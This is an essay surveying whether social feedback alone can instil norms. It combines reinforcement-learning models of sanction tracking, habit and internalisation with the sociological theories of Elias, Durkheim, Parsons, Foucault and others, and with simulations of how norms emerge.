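# Can norms be instilled by social feedback alone, or do learners need prior dispositions?

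## What it means to internalise a norm and what counts as a prior disposition

People internalise a norm when they start to follow a social rule for its own sake, having previously followed it because of how others would react. A toddler leaves another child's toy alone because a parent is frowning; thirty years later, the same person leaves a stranger's bag alone in an empty waiting room. Sociologists have long treated this change as one of the foundations of social order, and psychologists have studied how parents bring it about. Researchers still disagree about how much the learner has to contribute. Some hold that ordinary learning from praise and blame is enough, while others hold that praise and blame work only on a mind that evolution or culture has already prepared for them. Researchers who train groups of artificial agents face the same question in practice, since a programmer has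 to supply whatever the agents' social experience does not.

### Norms, sanctions and internalisation

A norm is a shared standard that classes behaviour as approved or disapproved and that a group upholds with sanctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) counts rules against theft and promise-breaking as norms, along with rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk. A sanction is any act that conveys approval or disapproval of behaviour, such as praise, a frown, a fine or imprisonment.

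*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) points out that sanctions are evidence that a norm exists and also give people a motive to comply with it. Someone can learn a norm from this evidence without internalising it. A confidence trickster, for example, may understand a community's rules better than its members do but follow them only while it benefits them to do so. Such a person has normative competence, which is the ability to infer from others' behaviour and sanctions what a community permits and to act on it.

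Internalisation concerns why an agent follows a norm. *Norm internalization in artificial societies* (Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte, 2010) defines it as a mental process that takes social norms as inputs and yields new terminal goals, which are goals an agent pursues for their own sake. Someone who wants to go to the beach tomorrow only because they expect sunshine will drop the plan when the forecast changes. Similarly, compliance with a norm usually depends on expecting a sanction. Once an agent has internalised the norm, its goal depends only on the belief that the norm exists. This matters for testing, because an agent that stops complying after its group has abandoned a norm may still have internalised it.

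Complying with a norm without thinking is also different from internalising it. Andrighetto and colleagues discuss the modeller Joshua Epstein's view that internalising a norm means learning not to think about it, as when people get dressed in the morning without considering whether to go naked. They object that this view blurs the difference between a sense of duty and a habit, and that it doesn't explain flexible behaviour. For example, a driver who stops at every red light by reflex will still drive on when a police officer waves the traffic through.

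Someone who has internalised a norm can still break it. The norm gives them a motive to comply, but a large enough temptation can outweigh that motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a diner who feels motivated to follow a norm of tipping 20% but keeps the money anyway.

### Learning from reward

Much of the argument about whether feedback is enough uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. Reward is a number that measures how good an immediate outcome was for the agent. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the value of a state as the reward that the agent can expect to accumulate from that state onwards.

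Agents have to estimate values from experience. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard update rule, which for a single self-contained choice comes down to this:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward received − old estimate)

The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. Where one situation leads to another, the rule also adds in the estimated value of what comes next, so an event that regularly precedes harm gets a bad value too. For example, a learner who at first minded only being slapped can come to mind the raised eyebrow that precedes the slap. The learner must also explore by occasionally taking an action it rates poorly. One common method is to choose at random a small, fixed share of the time.

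Learners differ in what they store. Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues (2018), in *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies*, illustrate this with a patient who avoids coffee shops. In model-based choice, she reasons through the consequences, predicting that the customers will be well dressed, notice her clothes and mock her. In model-free choice, she retains only the expectation that coffee shops bring trouble. If she finds out that the customers dress casually, she can revise her model-based reasoning immediately, but the model-free expectation changes only when she goes in and nothing bad happens.

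Some agents also receive intrinsic reward, which comes from their own design and adds to the reward from the environment. In *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Barto and Şimşek placed an agent in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a bell and a toy monkey, and rewarded it for being surprised by changes in light and sound. As its predictions improved, the reward faded and the agent moved on to something else. A designer could also build in an internal penalty for breaking a norm, but unlike the reward for surprise, that penalty would have to persist.

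In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in a shared environment. Each agent's environment includes the others, whose behaviour changes as they learn. A sanction is just something one agent does to another.

### Three agents that comply

Suppose an agent repeatedly has the chance to break a norm. It gains 4 from each violation and 0 from complying. Others catch half of all violations, and the agent loses 20 each time it is caught. The expected value of violating is 4 − (0.5 × 20) = −6, so an agent that has learned this will comply. Then enforcement stops for good, and the agent would gain 4 from every violation.

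A sanction-tracking agent complies only because, and only as far as, it expects a sanction. It represents the chance of being caught, p, and calculates the expected payoff from violating the norm, 4 − 20p, which is positive whenever p is below 20%. If it learns that enforcement has ended, it violates the norm at the next opportunity.

Another agent shows habitual compliance. It complies because of values that it learned under past sanctions and has not yet unlearned. Suppose it is a model-free learner with a learning rate of 0.1 and an estimate of −6 for violating. News that enforcement has ended has no effect on it, because it stores only this estimate and no information about enforcement. The estimate changes only when the agent violates. After one unpunished violation, with a reward of 4, it rises to −6 + 0.1 × (4 + 6) = −5, after two to −4.1, and after n to 4 − 10 × 0.9ⁿ. Eight violations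 bring it to about −0.3 and the ninth to about +0.1, at which point violating looks worthwhile. If the agent tries a violation at one opportunity in a hundred, nine violations take about 900 opportunities. An observer would see 99% compliance throughout that period, despite the absence of enforcement. At a learning rate of 0.01, the switch takes 92 violations, or about 9,200 opportunities. An agent that never explores will comply forever.

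The agent that has internalised the norm suffers an inner penalty of 6 whenever it violates the norm. Without enforcement, violating is worth 4 − 6 = −2 to it. However often it experiments, its estimate of that value settles towards −2 and never reaches zero. This agent too would switch to violating if the gain from doing so rose from 4 to 7.

| | While others enforce the norm | On learning that enforcement has ended | If enforcement ends unannounced |
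|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction tracking | Complies | Violates at once | Violates once it puts the chance of being caught below 20% |
| Habitual compliance | Complies | Goes on complying | Complies for about 900 opportunities, then violates |
| Internalisation | Complies | Goes on complying | Goes on complying |

The sociologist Scott would question whether the bottom two rows differ in kind. Andrighetto and colleagues report that he explained internalisation by reinforcement learning and held that it produces robust compliance as long as external sanctions never vanish entirely. The example shows how occasional enforcement can sustain compliance. If others still catch one violation in ten, violating has an expected value of +2, but on the average course of learning the habitual complier needs 14 violations to discover this, which takes about 1,400 opportunities. If others catch more than one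 in five, the habitual complier has no reason to change. On Scott's view, then, what people call conscience could be a habit maintained by occasional sanctions.

Andrighetto and colleagues reply that people in ultimatum games keep to fair divisions even when unobserved. In these games, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Their reply is weaker than it seems, because someone who complies out of habit would also behave well in a short unobserved session.

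### What a removal test has to rule out

The natural way to tell these agents apart is a removal test, in which we remove the sanctions, or make it known that they are impossible, and see whether compliance continues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes instrumental from intrinsic motivation in the same way, since instrumental compliance ends when the reward, punishment or expectation behind it does. But a habitual complier will also pass the test if it is too short, and habits in animals can persist long after the sanctions end.

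Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidance learning*, describe an experiment in which dogs learned to jump a barrier at the sound of a buzzer that had been paired with electric shock. The dogs kept jumping long after the experimenters had permanently switched off the shock device. This persistence involved successful avoidance but no norm. According to *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability*, a rat that always avoids the shock cannot find out that the shock has gone. Ignorance does not fully explain the persistence, however, because rats of one anxious strain reduced their avoidance within a session without shocks, then made the avoidance response again on the first trial of the next session.

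Any learner that avoids options it rates badly faces the same trap, which Denrell and March (2001) called the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. Such a learner keeps choosing the options it overrates and so corrects those estimates, but it doesn't try the options it underrates and so never learns that they are better than it thought. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extended the argument to learners that still sample a disliked option, but less often. Past punishment can likewise keep people following a norm for a very long time without having given them any new goal.

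A good removal test therefore has to run long enough, as measured by the number of unpunished violations rather than by time. Experimenters learn more from a week in which everybody tries breaking the rule ten times than from ten years in which nobody tries. But sanctions are also evidence that a norm exists, so their prolonged absence may lead people to conclude that the norm has lapsed. Even someone who had internalised it would then have grounds to stop following it. Experimenters therefore need a way to remove the penalty while keeping the norm visibly in force.

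The test should also include new settings. A learned value may be tied to one room or one kind of temptation, whereas someone who has adopted a rule as a goal should apply it even where nobody has ever punished them. Such transfer suggests that the agent has adopted the rule but does not prove it, because learned avoidance also spreads. In one experiment that Krypotos and colleagues review, people learned to group arbitrary symbols together and then received shocks after one of them. They then avoided other symbols from the same group that had never preceded a shock.

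Finally, the agent has to know that nobody is watching. Otherwise a sanction tracker will also comply, in case somebody is. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) comes closest to meeting this condition, in online experiments with 14,034 people. In the basic task, participants moved a circle across a screen, past a traffic light, and lost money every second. The instructions stated the rule, which was to wait for green, and explained that moving as fast as possible earned the most. Participants acted alone and anonymously, there was no penalty, and breaking the rule hurt nobody. Between 55% and 70% waited, giving up roughly half of what they could have earned.

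Some of that compliance may reflect social expectations rather than internalisation. Nearly everyone thought that others would consider rule-breaking inappropriate, and such expectations can affect people even when they are alone. So Gächter and colleagues asked further participants what they would do depending on how many other people disapproved of rule-breaking or followed the rule. Only 22% to 23% would wait whatever the others thought or did. In a later version, where breaking the rule also cancelled a charitable donation, a 10% chance of losing all their money barely changed people's behaviour, while a 90% chance raised compliance from 62% to 78%. Responsiveness to sanctions, sensitivity to expectations and unconditional respect for the rule were all present in the same population.

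These participants had read the rule only minutes earlier, and nobody had ever punished them for breaking it, so their compliance cannot have been a habit attached to that particular rule. It may have come from a general respect for rules, or from a habit of obedience that a lifetime of discipline had extended to rules in general. The experiment does not distinguish between the two.

Asking agents about their expectations can reveal what their behaviour does not. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, argue that identical cooperation among artificial agents can reflect shared expectations, strategic incentives or imitation. They had groups of small language models play a game in which each player decides how much to pay into a common pot, and privately asked each agent what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable. The agents converged more closely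 on what was typical than on what was acceptable, a difference that contributions alone would not have shown. But asking the questions raised contributions in all four model families, and agents saw their earlier answers when they made later decisions. Such answers are useful evidence about what accompanies compliance, but they do not clearly establish the motive.

### What feedback cannot supply, and the ladder of dispositions

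The worked example assumed an inner cost of 6 without explaining its source, and the dispute is about what that source could be. A learner with a fixed reward function can update its values as it learns that violating a norm leads to pain, and later that it no longer does, but these updates do not make violation painful in itself. For social feedback to create a new terminal goal, the learner must already have something that turns feedback into goals. The alternative is to accept, as Scott does, that internalisation is only durable habit.

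An even more basic requirement is a given reward function, without which, Barto and Şimşek write, the learning problem has no coherent definition. They also write that "the critic is in an animal's head", although diagrams of reinforcement learning usually show reward coming from the environment. A pat on the head or a word of praise is an external stimulus that rewards only because the organism's internal processes convert it into a reward signal. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) made the origin of that conversion a research question. The answer begins with evolution for animals and with a programmer for machines. Definitions of sanctions can obscure the fact that whether a sanction punishes depends on the recipient. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), for example, describes a sanction as an event in which one agent makes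 its disapproval of another known, and adds that this is typically punishing to the recipient.

"Feedback alone" therefore cannot mean "no dispositions". A prior disposition is anything that a learner brings to social feedback and that the feedback did not itself create. It need not be inborn. A language, a religious upbringing or ten years at school can all be prior to the feedback that a new employee receives in the first week at work. The candidates that theorists have proposed form a rough ladder, ordered by how much of the finished product the learner already has at the start:

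1. Learning from reward at all. Some things, such as food and pain, already count as good or bad, and the learner adjusts its behaviour to get or avoid them. Disapproval matters only as a sign of something worse, and it loses its force if nothing worse follows.
2. Caring about approval. A frown is unpleasant in itself, so disapproval can go on working with no further penalty behind it. This does not yet explain restraint when no one will ever know.
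3. Expecting that rules exist. The learner takes a scolding as evidence of a general standard and tries to work out whom it binds and when. A learner without this expectation merely lowers its estimate of one act in one place.
4. Wanting to comply or enforce. Once the learner has identified a rule, a motive to keep it, and perhaps to make others keep it, follows without further training. The philosophers Sripada and Stich propose an inborn mechanism of this type.
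5. Favouring particular norms. The learner starts out with some of the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives prohibitions on incest and on intentional harm as the usual candidates.

The steps are not strictly cumulative, since a creature could have an inborn aversion to incest and no interest in anyone's approval. A learner may also acquire a disposition that another theory treats as innate. If frowns reliably come before blows, for example, an agent that at first minds only blows will learn to mind frowns, and will go on minding them until it notices that the link has broken.

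Psychologists disagree about how much a learner must start with, and much of the disagreement concerns norm psychology, the mental mechanisms by which people acquire, follow and enforce norms. Some hold that these mechanisms evolved specifically for norms, which implies that learners start with at least an expectation that there are rules. Others appeal to domain-general learning mechanisms, which serve many tasks. For example, a learner might pick up statistical regularities in what other people do. Those who hold this view still have to assume that the learner has a sense of reward, and most would also assume some interest in other people.

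## How sociologists explain outside constraint turning into self-restraint

Sociologists have usually studied internalisation by asking what kind of social life leads people to restrain themselves. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave an early answer in *Leviathan* (1651). As Wickham and Evers (2012) explain in *Elias in the Footsteps of Hobbes?*, he held that subjects check their passions because they fear a sovereign with the power of life and death over them. Hobbes's subject could be a pure sanction tracker, whose restraint would end with the sovereign's power. The German sociologist Norbert Elias (1897–1990) tried to explain how such fear could turn into restraint that works without a sovereign. He called control by others external constraint (*Fremdzwang*) and control by oneself self-restraint (*Selbstzwang*), and argued that over several centuries the balance in Europe had shifted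 towards self-restraint.

### Elias's theory of the civilising process

Elias published *The Civilizing Process* in 1939, in exile from Nazi Germany. Linklater and Mennell (2010) write in *Norbert Elias, The Civilizing Process* that he wanted to understand how Europeans came to see themselves as civilised and others as barbaric, without endorsing that view. His explanation links the rise of states with changes in how people felt and behaved.

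The explanation begins with violence among the many small lords who competed for land in Western Europe in the Middle Ages. The winners absorbed their neighbours, and larger territories could support larger armies, which won still more land. Eventually a few rulers held monopolies of force and taxation, each of which helped to maintain the other. Such a ruler can punish a subject who attacks a neighbour. He also makes restraint safer, because someone who holds back can expect others to do the same, whereas among armed rivals he would risk his life. Elwell notes in *Norbert Elias* that before the state, people constantly had to fear attack and the loss of their property, and that a stable monopoly made life predictable enough for planning to be worthwhile.

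Peace also allowed trade, towns and specialised work to grow, so people came to depend on longer chains of other people, many of them strangers. In Elias's view, anyone who lashed out at an opponent now disturbed the network that supported his own position, so people had to anticipate how others would react and control their behaviour more consistently. *Time and Taboo, Civilisation and Science*, an overview from about 1980, repeats his comparison of medieval and modern road travel. Medieval travellers needed the temperament to fight off an attacker, whereas modern drivers mainly risk accidents and need to keep their temper.

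At the French court, members of the old warrior nobility depended on royal favour and competed for rank through etiquette and intrigue. A courtier who lost his temper could lose his position, so he needed great self-control. But foresight alone does not produce internalisation, and he might still have been a sanction tracker who restrained himself only to keep the king's favour.

Elias used shame to explain how outside constraint becomes self-restraint. People of higher rank made others feel inferior for falling short of the prevailing standard, and, as Wouters writes in *Manners*, fear of social superiors gradually took on the character of an inner fear. Adults then taught the standard to their children as something natural. According to Elwell, in *The Sociology of Norbert Elias*, the family took over this training with the rise of the middle class, and people came to restrain themselves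 even when alone. Wickham and Evers quote Elias's description of the result as "inner anxieties" that bind people to a learned code almost automatically. On this account, nobody has to complete the change within a single lifetime, because a courtier who watches his manners for the king's sake can raise a child who finds the same lapses disgusting.

Elias described shame both as an anxiety that habit reproduces automatically and as a conflict with a part of oneself. Habit alone would produce only habitual compliance, while a conflict with oneself is closer to internalisation, but his theory does not clearly separate the two. He insisted that nobody had planned the shift from outside constraint to self-restraint and that it could reverse.

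### How the reasons for not spitting changed

Elias drew his main evidence about changing standards from books of manners, and arranged extracts from them in chronological order. Corvus Fugit's *1939* (2018), a blog post, reproduces his series on spitting, including these examples:

| Source | Advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medieval table rules | Do not spit on or across the table, or into the washing basin | It is discourteous |
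| Erasmus, 1530 | Turn away to spit, and tread on anything purulent | It might land on someone or nauseate them |
| Courtin, 1672 | Do not spit on the ground in front of people of rank | It is now indecent, though it used to be acceptable |
| La Salle, 1729 | Use a handkerchief in church, in great houses and wherever the floor is waxed, but do not swallow what you should spit out | Spitting too often disgusts others, and swallowing can nauseate them |
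| La Salle, 1774 edition | Use a handkerchief in all clean places, and punish children who spit at playmates | Spitting at people is unpardonably gross |
| *The Habits of Good Society*, 1859 | Never spit | It is disgusting at all times, coarse and very bad for the health |

Erasmus explained whom the reader might offend, but the 1859 author condemned spitting whether or not anyone else was there to see it. Health also appears as a reason only in the last extract. Goudsblom (1986), in *Public Health and the Civilizing Process*, reports that health arguments against spitting did not appear before the nineteenth century, although modern readers tend to assume that better knowledge of hygiene drove such changes. Earlier, while spitting was still acceptable, people thought it unhealthy to retain sputum, and Erasmus called it foolish to value civility more than health. The Italian writer Giovanni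 della Casa even advised readers not to wash their hands on returning to company from "private places", because the washing would give others disagreeable thoughts. Social disapproval seems to have come first, and people later cited hygiene to justify a standard they already felt.

Children became an important audience for this training. La Salle wrote *The Rules of Christian Decorum and Civility* (1703, translated 1990) for pupils of the Christian Schools. In the 1774 edition, the chapter on yawning, spitting and coughing shrank from four pages to one. On Elias's reading, later authors had less to say because readers took the basic rules for granted. But the subject may also have become too embarrassing to discuss at length, or the editor may have had other priorities.

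Manners books show what their writers recommended, but readers may have ignored the advice. The Folger Shakespeare Library's *Etiquette in early modern England (part 1)* (2017) describes a Renaissance shift towards enforcement by peer pressure. It quotes Elias's remark about medieval people that "by and large a great deal was let pass". According to Wouters, most British buses still had "No Spitting" signs in the 1960s, a century after *The Habits of Good Society* condemned spitting outright.

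Wouters adds that even the urge to spit has generally disappeared in the West. This differs from self-restraint, in which a person is still tempted but an inner penalty outweighs the gain. Someone who has lost the urge to spit gains nothing from spitting, so they need no penalty. If medieval people felt the need as often as the manners books suggest, centuries of social pressure changed what people wanted as well as what they allowed themselves to do.

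Harsh enforcement did not always have such effects. Goudsblom describes the health boards that northern Italian cities set up against the plague, which quarantined ships, closed markets and confined people to their homes. The state backed these rules with force, but people continually evaded them, and the poor often lacked the means to comply. Everyday manners changed little, though the officials did learn restraint. Reporting an outbreak damaged a city's own trade, but the boards depended on one another's reports, and their long-term interest in a trustworthy network outweighed the temptation to conceal outbreaks. Elias's emphasis on mutual dependence fits this contrast. Still, an official who reports honestly in order to keep receiving honest reports may only be responding to sanctions.

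Elias may have given the state too large a role. Wickham and Evers cite a study of the Djuka of Suriname, who had no distinct central authority but expected all adults to show a high degree of restraint and strongly censured aggression. Close dependence on others may therefore be enough to produce self-restraint. According to *The Theory of the Civilizing Process*, other critics accuse Elias of treating history as though it had a goal, taking a Europe-centred view and misrepresenting Europe itself. The ethnologist Hans Peter Duerr, for example, denied that medieval Europeans had been less subject to shame and restriction than later Europeans.

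### What Elias took to be inborn

Elias did not think social pressure acted on a blank mind. *Time and Taboo* quotes him as saying there is "no zero-point". Medieval people expressed their feelings more freely than later generations, but they also lived with social controls. Steven Pinker, in a passage from *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that Ellopos reprints, credits Elias with claiming only that Europeans had strengthened a mental faculty that was always part of human nature. Pinker also suggests that self-control may work like a muscle, so that practice at the dinner table helps people stop themselves from killing. If so, training in manners would strengthen a general ability without determining how people use it. A courtier could use the same self-control to keep a promise or to wait for the best moment to take revenge.

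In later works Elias described the biological side more directly. *El papel de la naturaleza física y biológica en la sociología* (Romero Moñivas, 2017) quotes a 1970 passage in which Elias argues that human beings can and must learn to direct their conduct, because inborn impulses steer them less than they steer other animals. In a 1986 dictionary entry on civilisation, Elias wrote that people are not civilised by nature but have a natural disposition that makes civilising possible under certain conditions. They can learn to hold back a momentary impulse or redirect it towards another goal. Because they lack an inborn regulation of their drives, they have to develop this disposition by learning their society's controls.

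Elias's essay "On Human Beings and Their Emotions" (1987) puts the same idea in an evolutionary setting. Volpato (2000), in *Sob que máscara retornará o recalcado?*, summarises its three hypotheses: all animals combine innate and learned behaviour, but only in humans has learned behaviour become clearly dominant; humans have to learn more than other species to survive; and human emotions, like the rest of human behaviour, mix innate and learned elements. Elias's main example is speech. Babies start with innate sounds, which language gradually overlays as their bodies mature and they learn from older people. He called this a "love-and-learn" relationship because it involves the child's feelings as much as the intellect.

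Romero Moñivas finds this picture of human nature flexible and rather vague, and places it close to the blank slate, though Elias never adopted that idea. Of the dispositions on the ladder in the previous section, Elias assumes learning from reward and, given the role he assigns to affection and the fear of losing status, some concern for what others think. He also assumes a capacity to inhibit impulses, which is not on the ladder because it concerns how people carry out restraint rather than how they recognise norms. He does not propose an inborn expectation of rules or an inborn motive to enforce them. But manners books could not show that people lack these two dispositions. If the dispositions are universal, writers and readers in every period had them, and historical changes in manners would look much the same as if nobody did.

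### Freud, Durkheim, Parsons and Foucault

*Time and Taboo* names Sigmund Freud as the greatest influence on *The Civilizing Process*. In *Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930), Freud argued that the outside pressure comes from the parents, on whom a helpless child depends. At first the child fears losing their love and refrains from bad behaviour only when they might find out. Freud thought that many adults never get beyond this stage, and that the community just takes the parents' place. Such adults are sanction trackers. Other people identify with their parents and develop an inner authority, the superego, which turns their own aggression inwards as guilt. The superego keeps its power because people cannot hide even their wishes from themselves.

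Freud's account relies less on feedback than this summary may suggest. He observed that a leniently raised child can develop a very strict conscience, and he attributed much of its severity to the child's own aggression towards the parents. In his view, then, the amount of punishment a child receives does not determine how guilty it will feel. According to Delmotte's *Norbert Elias*, Elias was more interested in showing that the formation of any superego has a social history.

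Émile Durkheim, a founder of French sociology, studied how this change happens in school. In *Moral Education*, a lecture course published in 1925, he described the outside constraint as the authority of a rule that stands above both teacher and pupil. He thought punishment matters mainly because it shows that the rule still holds after someone has broken it. Pain alone would teach a pupil to avoid getting caught. Under good discipline, pupils acquire a taste for regularity, respect for authority and an attachment to the group, and they accept the rules freely as they come to understand the reasons for them. Their self-restraint lasts because of this attachment and understanding.

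Durkheim counted on children's readiness to form habits, their openness to commands from an adult with authority, and their sympathy with others, even though he once called the child's mind very nearly a blank slate. His theory of punishment also requires that pupils already expect rules to exist, so that they can understand a reprimand as a message about a rule.

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons combined Freud's and Durkheim's ideas in *The Social System* (1951). For Parsons, the pressure comes from other people's expectations and their reactions when someone meets or fails to meet them, beginning in the family. These experiences form need-dispositions, which are learned tendencies to want certain things and to respond to people in certain ways. When a group's values have shaped people's need-dispositions, restraint is stable because conforming both satisfies their own wants and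 earns approval. Parsons listed reinforcement, imitation and identification with others among the mechanisms of learning. He also assumed that human infants are unusually malleable, sensitive to others' attitudes and dependent on their responses. As long as approval continues, however, an observer cannot tell whether the need-disposition would sustain conformity by itself.

In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), the French philosopher Michel Foucault described a pressure that works without love or approval. Prisons, barracks, schools and factories observed people closely, drilled them in timed exercises and ranked them against a standard. His best-known illustration is the Panopticon, a prison design by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham in which inmates can never tell whether anyone is watching from the central tower. Because they could be watched at any moment, they supervise themselves.

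With the payoffs of the earlier example, an inmate complies whenever he thinks the chance of detection is above 20%. An inspector who watches only 10% of the time can keep him compliant if the inmate believes the figure is 50%. This is sanction tracking by someone who cannot check how often he is watched, and it could end on the day he finds the tower empty. Habits formed by drill might last longer. Foucault also thought that examinations and rankings teach people to judge themselves by an institution's categories. This comes closer to internalisation, but he says little about why people would come to care about measuring up. He assumes less about the learner's nature than the other theorists discussed here, but he best explains the kind of self-supervision that is easiest to undo.

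### Wrong's charge of an oversocialised view

In 1961 Dennis Wrong published "The Oversocialized Conception of Man in Modern Sociology", aimed largely at Parsons. Hobbes had asked what keeps people from a war of all against all. Modern sociologists answered that people internalise norms and want the approval of others. Wrong objected that this answer left people with so little reason to break the rules that Hobbes's question no longer arose.

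Wrong traced part of the error to a change in the meaning of internalisation. For Freud, someone who has internalised a norm feels guilty about violating it but may still violate it. Sociologists who borrowed the idea had come to equate internalisation with learning or even habit, and so took regular conformity as evidence of it. He also thought that these sociologists exaggerated the desire for approval. Human beings are, in his phrase, social without being entirely socialised, because they have bodies and sexual drives, and they pursue power and material interests even when others disapprove.

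Parsons answered Wrong in 1962, and he already had a partial defence in *The Social System*. Its chapter on deviance describes people who feel ambivalent about norms they have internalised, so Parsons had not treated conformity as automatic. But he attributed this ambivalence mainly to strained relations with other people, whereas Wrong had in mind drives that socialisation never fully masters. The charge applies less to Elias. As Delmotte explains, Elias thought civilisation had moved part of the struggle over violence inside highly self-controlled individuals, so the impulses remain.

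The sociologist Mark Granovetter developed the criticism differently in "Economic Action and Social Structure" (1985). He pointed out that oversocialised people are oddly isolated, because once they have internalised all the norms, their current relationships hardly affect what they do. Granovetter argued that continuing relationships do much to keep people honest. On that view, much of what looks like a firm conscience may depend on friends and colleagues who have always been present.

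### Looser manners and self-control

Many twentieth-century Europeans relaxed the strict manners of their grandparents, which appears to contradict Elias's theory. Elias had noticed this relaxation between the wars. He suggested that people could safely loosen particular rules because self-restraint in general had become more secure, and he called the result a "highly controlled decontrolling of emotions". *Time and Taboo* gives scantier beachwear and easier divorce as possible examples.

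The Dutch sociologist Cas Wouters developed this suggestion into a theory of informalisation, the process by which manners become more relaxed and varied while requiring more self-control. Looser manners require more self-control because people have to judge each situation for themselves instead of following a fixed rule. When chaperones disappeared, for instance, young couples had to manage desires and risks that the chaperones had managed for them. Wouters calls the automatic restraint of the older code "second nature" and the more conscious and flexible restraint that replaced it "third nature". Someone with a third nature can notice an impulse and decide whether to act on it, where an earlier generation would have suppressed it without thinking. On this view, the automatic restraint with which *The Civilizing Process* ends was a stage, and people can internalise a norm more deeply as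 they apply it less mechanically.

A theory that counts both stricter and looser manners as signs of growing self-control is difficult to refute. To test it, researchers would need a measure of self-control that does not depend on manners. If harassment increased after swimmers began to wear less, or if beaches had to bring back separate areas for men and women, that would count against Wouters's theory. If neither happened, the theory would have some support. But people on a crowded beach are being watched, so their good behaviour there does not show how they would behave unobserved.

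## The case that learning from other people's reactions is enough

Elias, Freud and Durkheim each credited the learner with something beyond a sense of reward, such as a dread of losing face, identification with parents or attachment to the group. The American sociologist John Finley Scott tried to explain moral commitment while assuming less. His *Internalization of norms* (1971) built on the behaviourist principle that people repeat acts that have been rewarded and give up acts that have been punished. He counted a norm as internalised when people follow it at some distance, in time or space, from anyone who would sanction them. This standard is looser than that of Andrighetto and colleagues, because it concerns only how people behave and not whether they have acquired a new goal.

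### How restraint can outrun the punisher

Suppose a child is scolded for reaching for the biscuits. The thought of reaching and the reach itself both come before the scolding, so the child learns to associate them with it and starts to feel uneasy at either one. Drawing the hand back ends the unease, and the relief rewards the restraint. After enough repetitions, the child holds back even when the parent is out of the room, because the child's own thoughts and movements now trigger the unease.

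The psychologists Justin Aronfreed and Arthur Reber tested part of this account in 1965. They scolded some boys for reaching for an attractive toy and others only after the boys had picked it up. Later, when left alone with such a toy, the boys who had been scolded while reaching were more likely to leave it untouched. Both groups had received the same disapproval, so the difference came from its timing, as one would expect if unease attaches to whatever comes just before the scolding. A few minutes alone with a toy can't show whether a boy has acquired a habit or a new goal, but Scott's theory requires only a habit.

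Scott says outside sanctions must never vanish altogether, but they can become rare. Behaviourists found that animals keep pressing a lever for longer after the food stops if it had come only occasionally. The simple update rule from the worked example does not predict this, since occasional food gives the lever a lower value than food every time. The usual explanation is that an animal used to long gaps takes longer to notice that the food has stopped. Likewise, someone who has always known punishment to be patchy learns little from getting away with something once. It would be evidence against Scott's theory if people still felt bound by a rule when they knew that enforcement had ended and had broken the rule many times without consequence.

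### Other people as critics

Babitz and Eldar, in *How social norms emerge* (2025), start from a model of reward learning that came after Scott's book, the actor-critic. In an actor-critic learner, one component (the actor) chooses what to do and another (the critic) scores the result. The score is a prediction error, meaning the difference between what happened and what the critic expected. Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015), in *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior*, explain that the critic teaches the actor by passing on a fraction of this error. The critic also uses the error to revise its own expectation, by the same update rule as in the worked example. A standard version of the actor's rule is:

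new preference for the act = old preference + learning rate × prediction error

Babitz and Eldar's addition is that other people criticise our actions too. In simplified form, the actor's rule becomes:

new preference for the act = old preference + learning rate × (own prediction error + other people's reactions)

Eldar (2025) names anger and gratitude as examples of the emotions that instill norms. The person affected by an action feels these emotions, whereas Elias and Freud relied on the wrongdoer's shame and guilt. The idea fits a broader theory in *Emotions as computations*, where Emanuel and Eldar argue that emotions serve to evaluate states, actions and uncertain prospects. Anger at someone is an evaluation of what that person did.

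In *How social norms emerge*, Babitz and Eldar simulated groups that learn this way. The groups became prosocial and favoured their own members. Their norms were sticky, and new ones spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, before levelling off. People conformed locally, while different groups settled on different norms. Babitz and Eldar consider their account the only one that produces all these patterns together.

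A simple example with invented numbers shows how one rule could have such varied effects. Someone who finds food decides how much to give a neighbour. The finder's score rises by 1 for each unit kept beyond the usual amount and falls by 1 for each extra unit given away. The neighbour's gratitude adds 0.5 to that score for each unit they receive above what they expected, and their anger subtracts 2 for each unit below it.

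Sharing can begin when the neighbour needs the food more than the finder does. If the neighbour is so hungry that one unit is worth three to them, the finder loses 1 by handing it over but gains 1.5 from the neighbour's gratitude, and so learns to share. A starving stranger in the next valley would benefit just as much, but the finder never experiences that stranger's gratitude or anger. The finder therefore becomes generous only to neighbours, without having started with any preference for them.

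Now suppose that everyone is reasonably well fed, so that a unit is worth the same to both, and that neighbours have come to expect 5 units. Handing over 4 scores 1 − 2 = −1, and handing over 6 scores −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the finder stays at 5. In another village, where people expect 2, everyone stays at 2 for the same reason. A migrant from the second village who goes on giving 2 in the first will keep 3 extra units but face anger worth −6, and will soon learn the local custom.

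The custom is also hard to shift. If a few villagers start giving 4, their neighbours' anger pushes them back to 5. But expectations follow behaviour. Once more than two-thirds of the village gives 4, the average expectation is low enough that giving 4 scores better than giving 5, and the change spreads by itself.

All of this depends on how much anger lowers the finder's score. If each missing unit lowered it by only 0.8, giving 4 would score 1 − 0.8 = +0.2, expectations would fall along with giving, and sharing would eventually stop. Someone also has to get angry. For instance, *Mathematical frameworks for the analysis of norms* (Sontuoso, 2024) reviews simulations in which foraging agents did better in the long run when they were rewarded for punishing others who picked poisonous berries.

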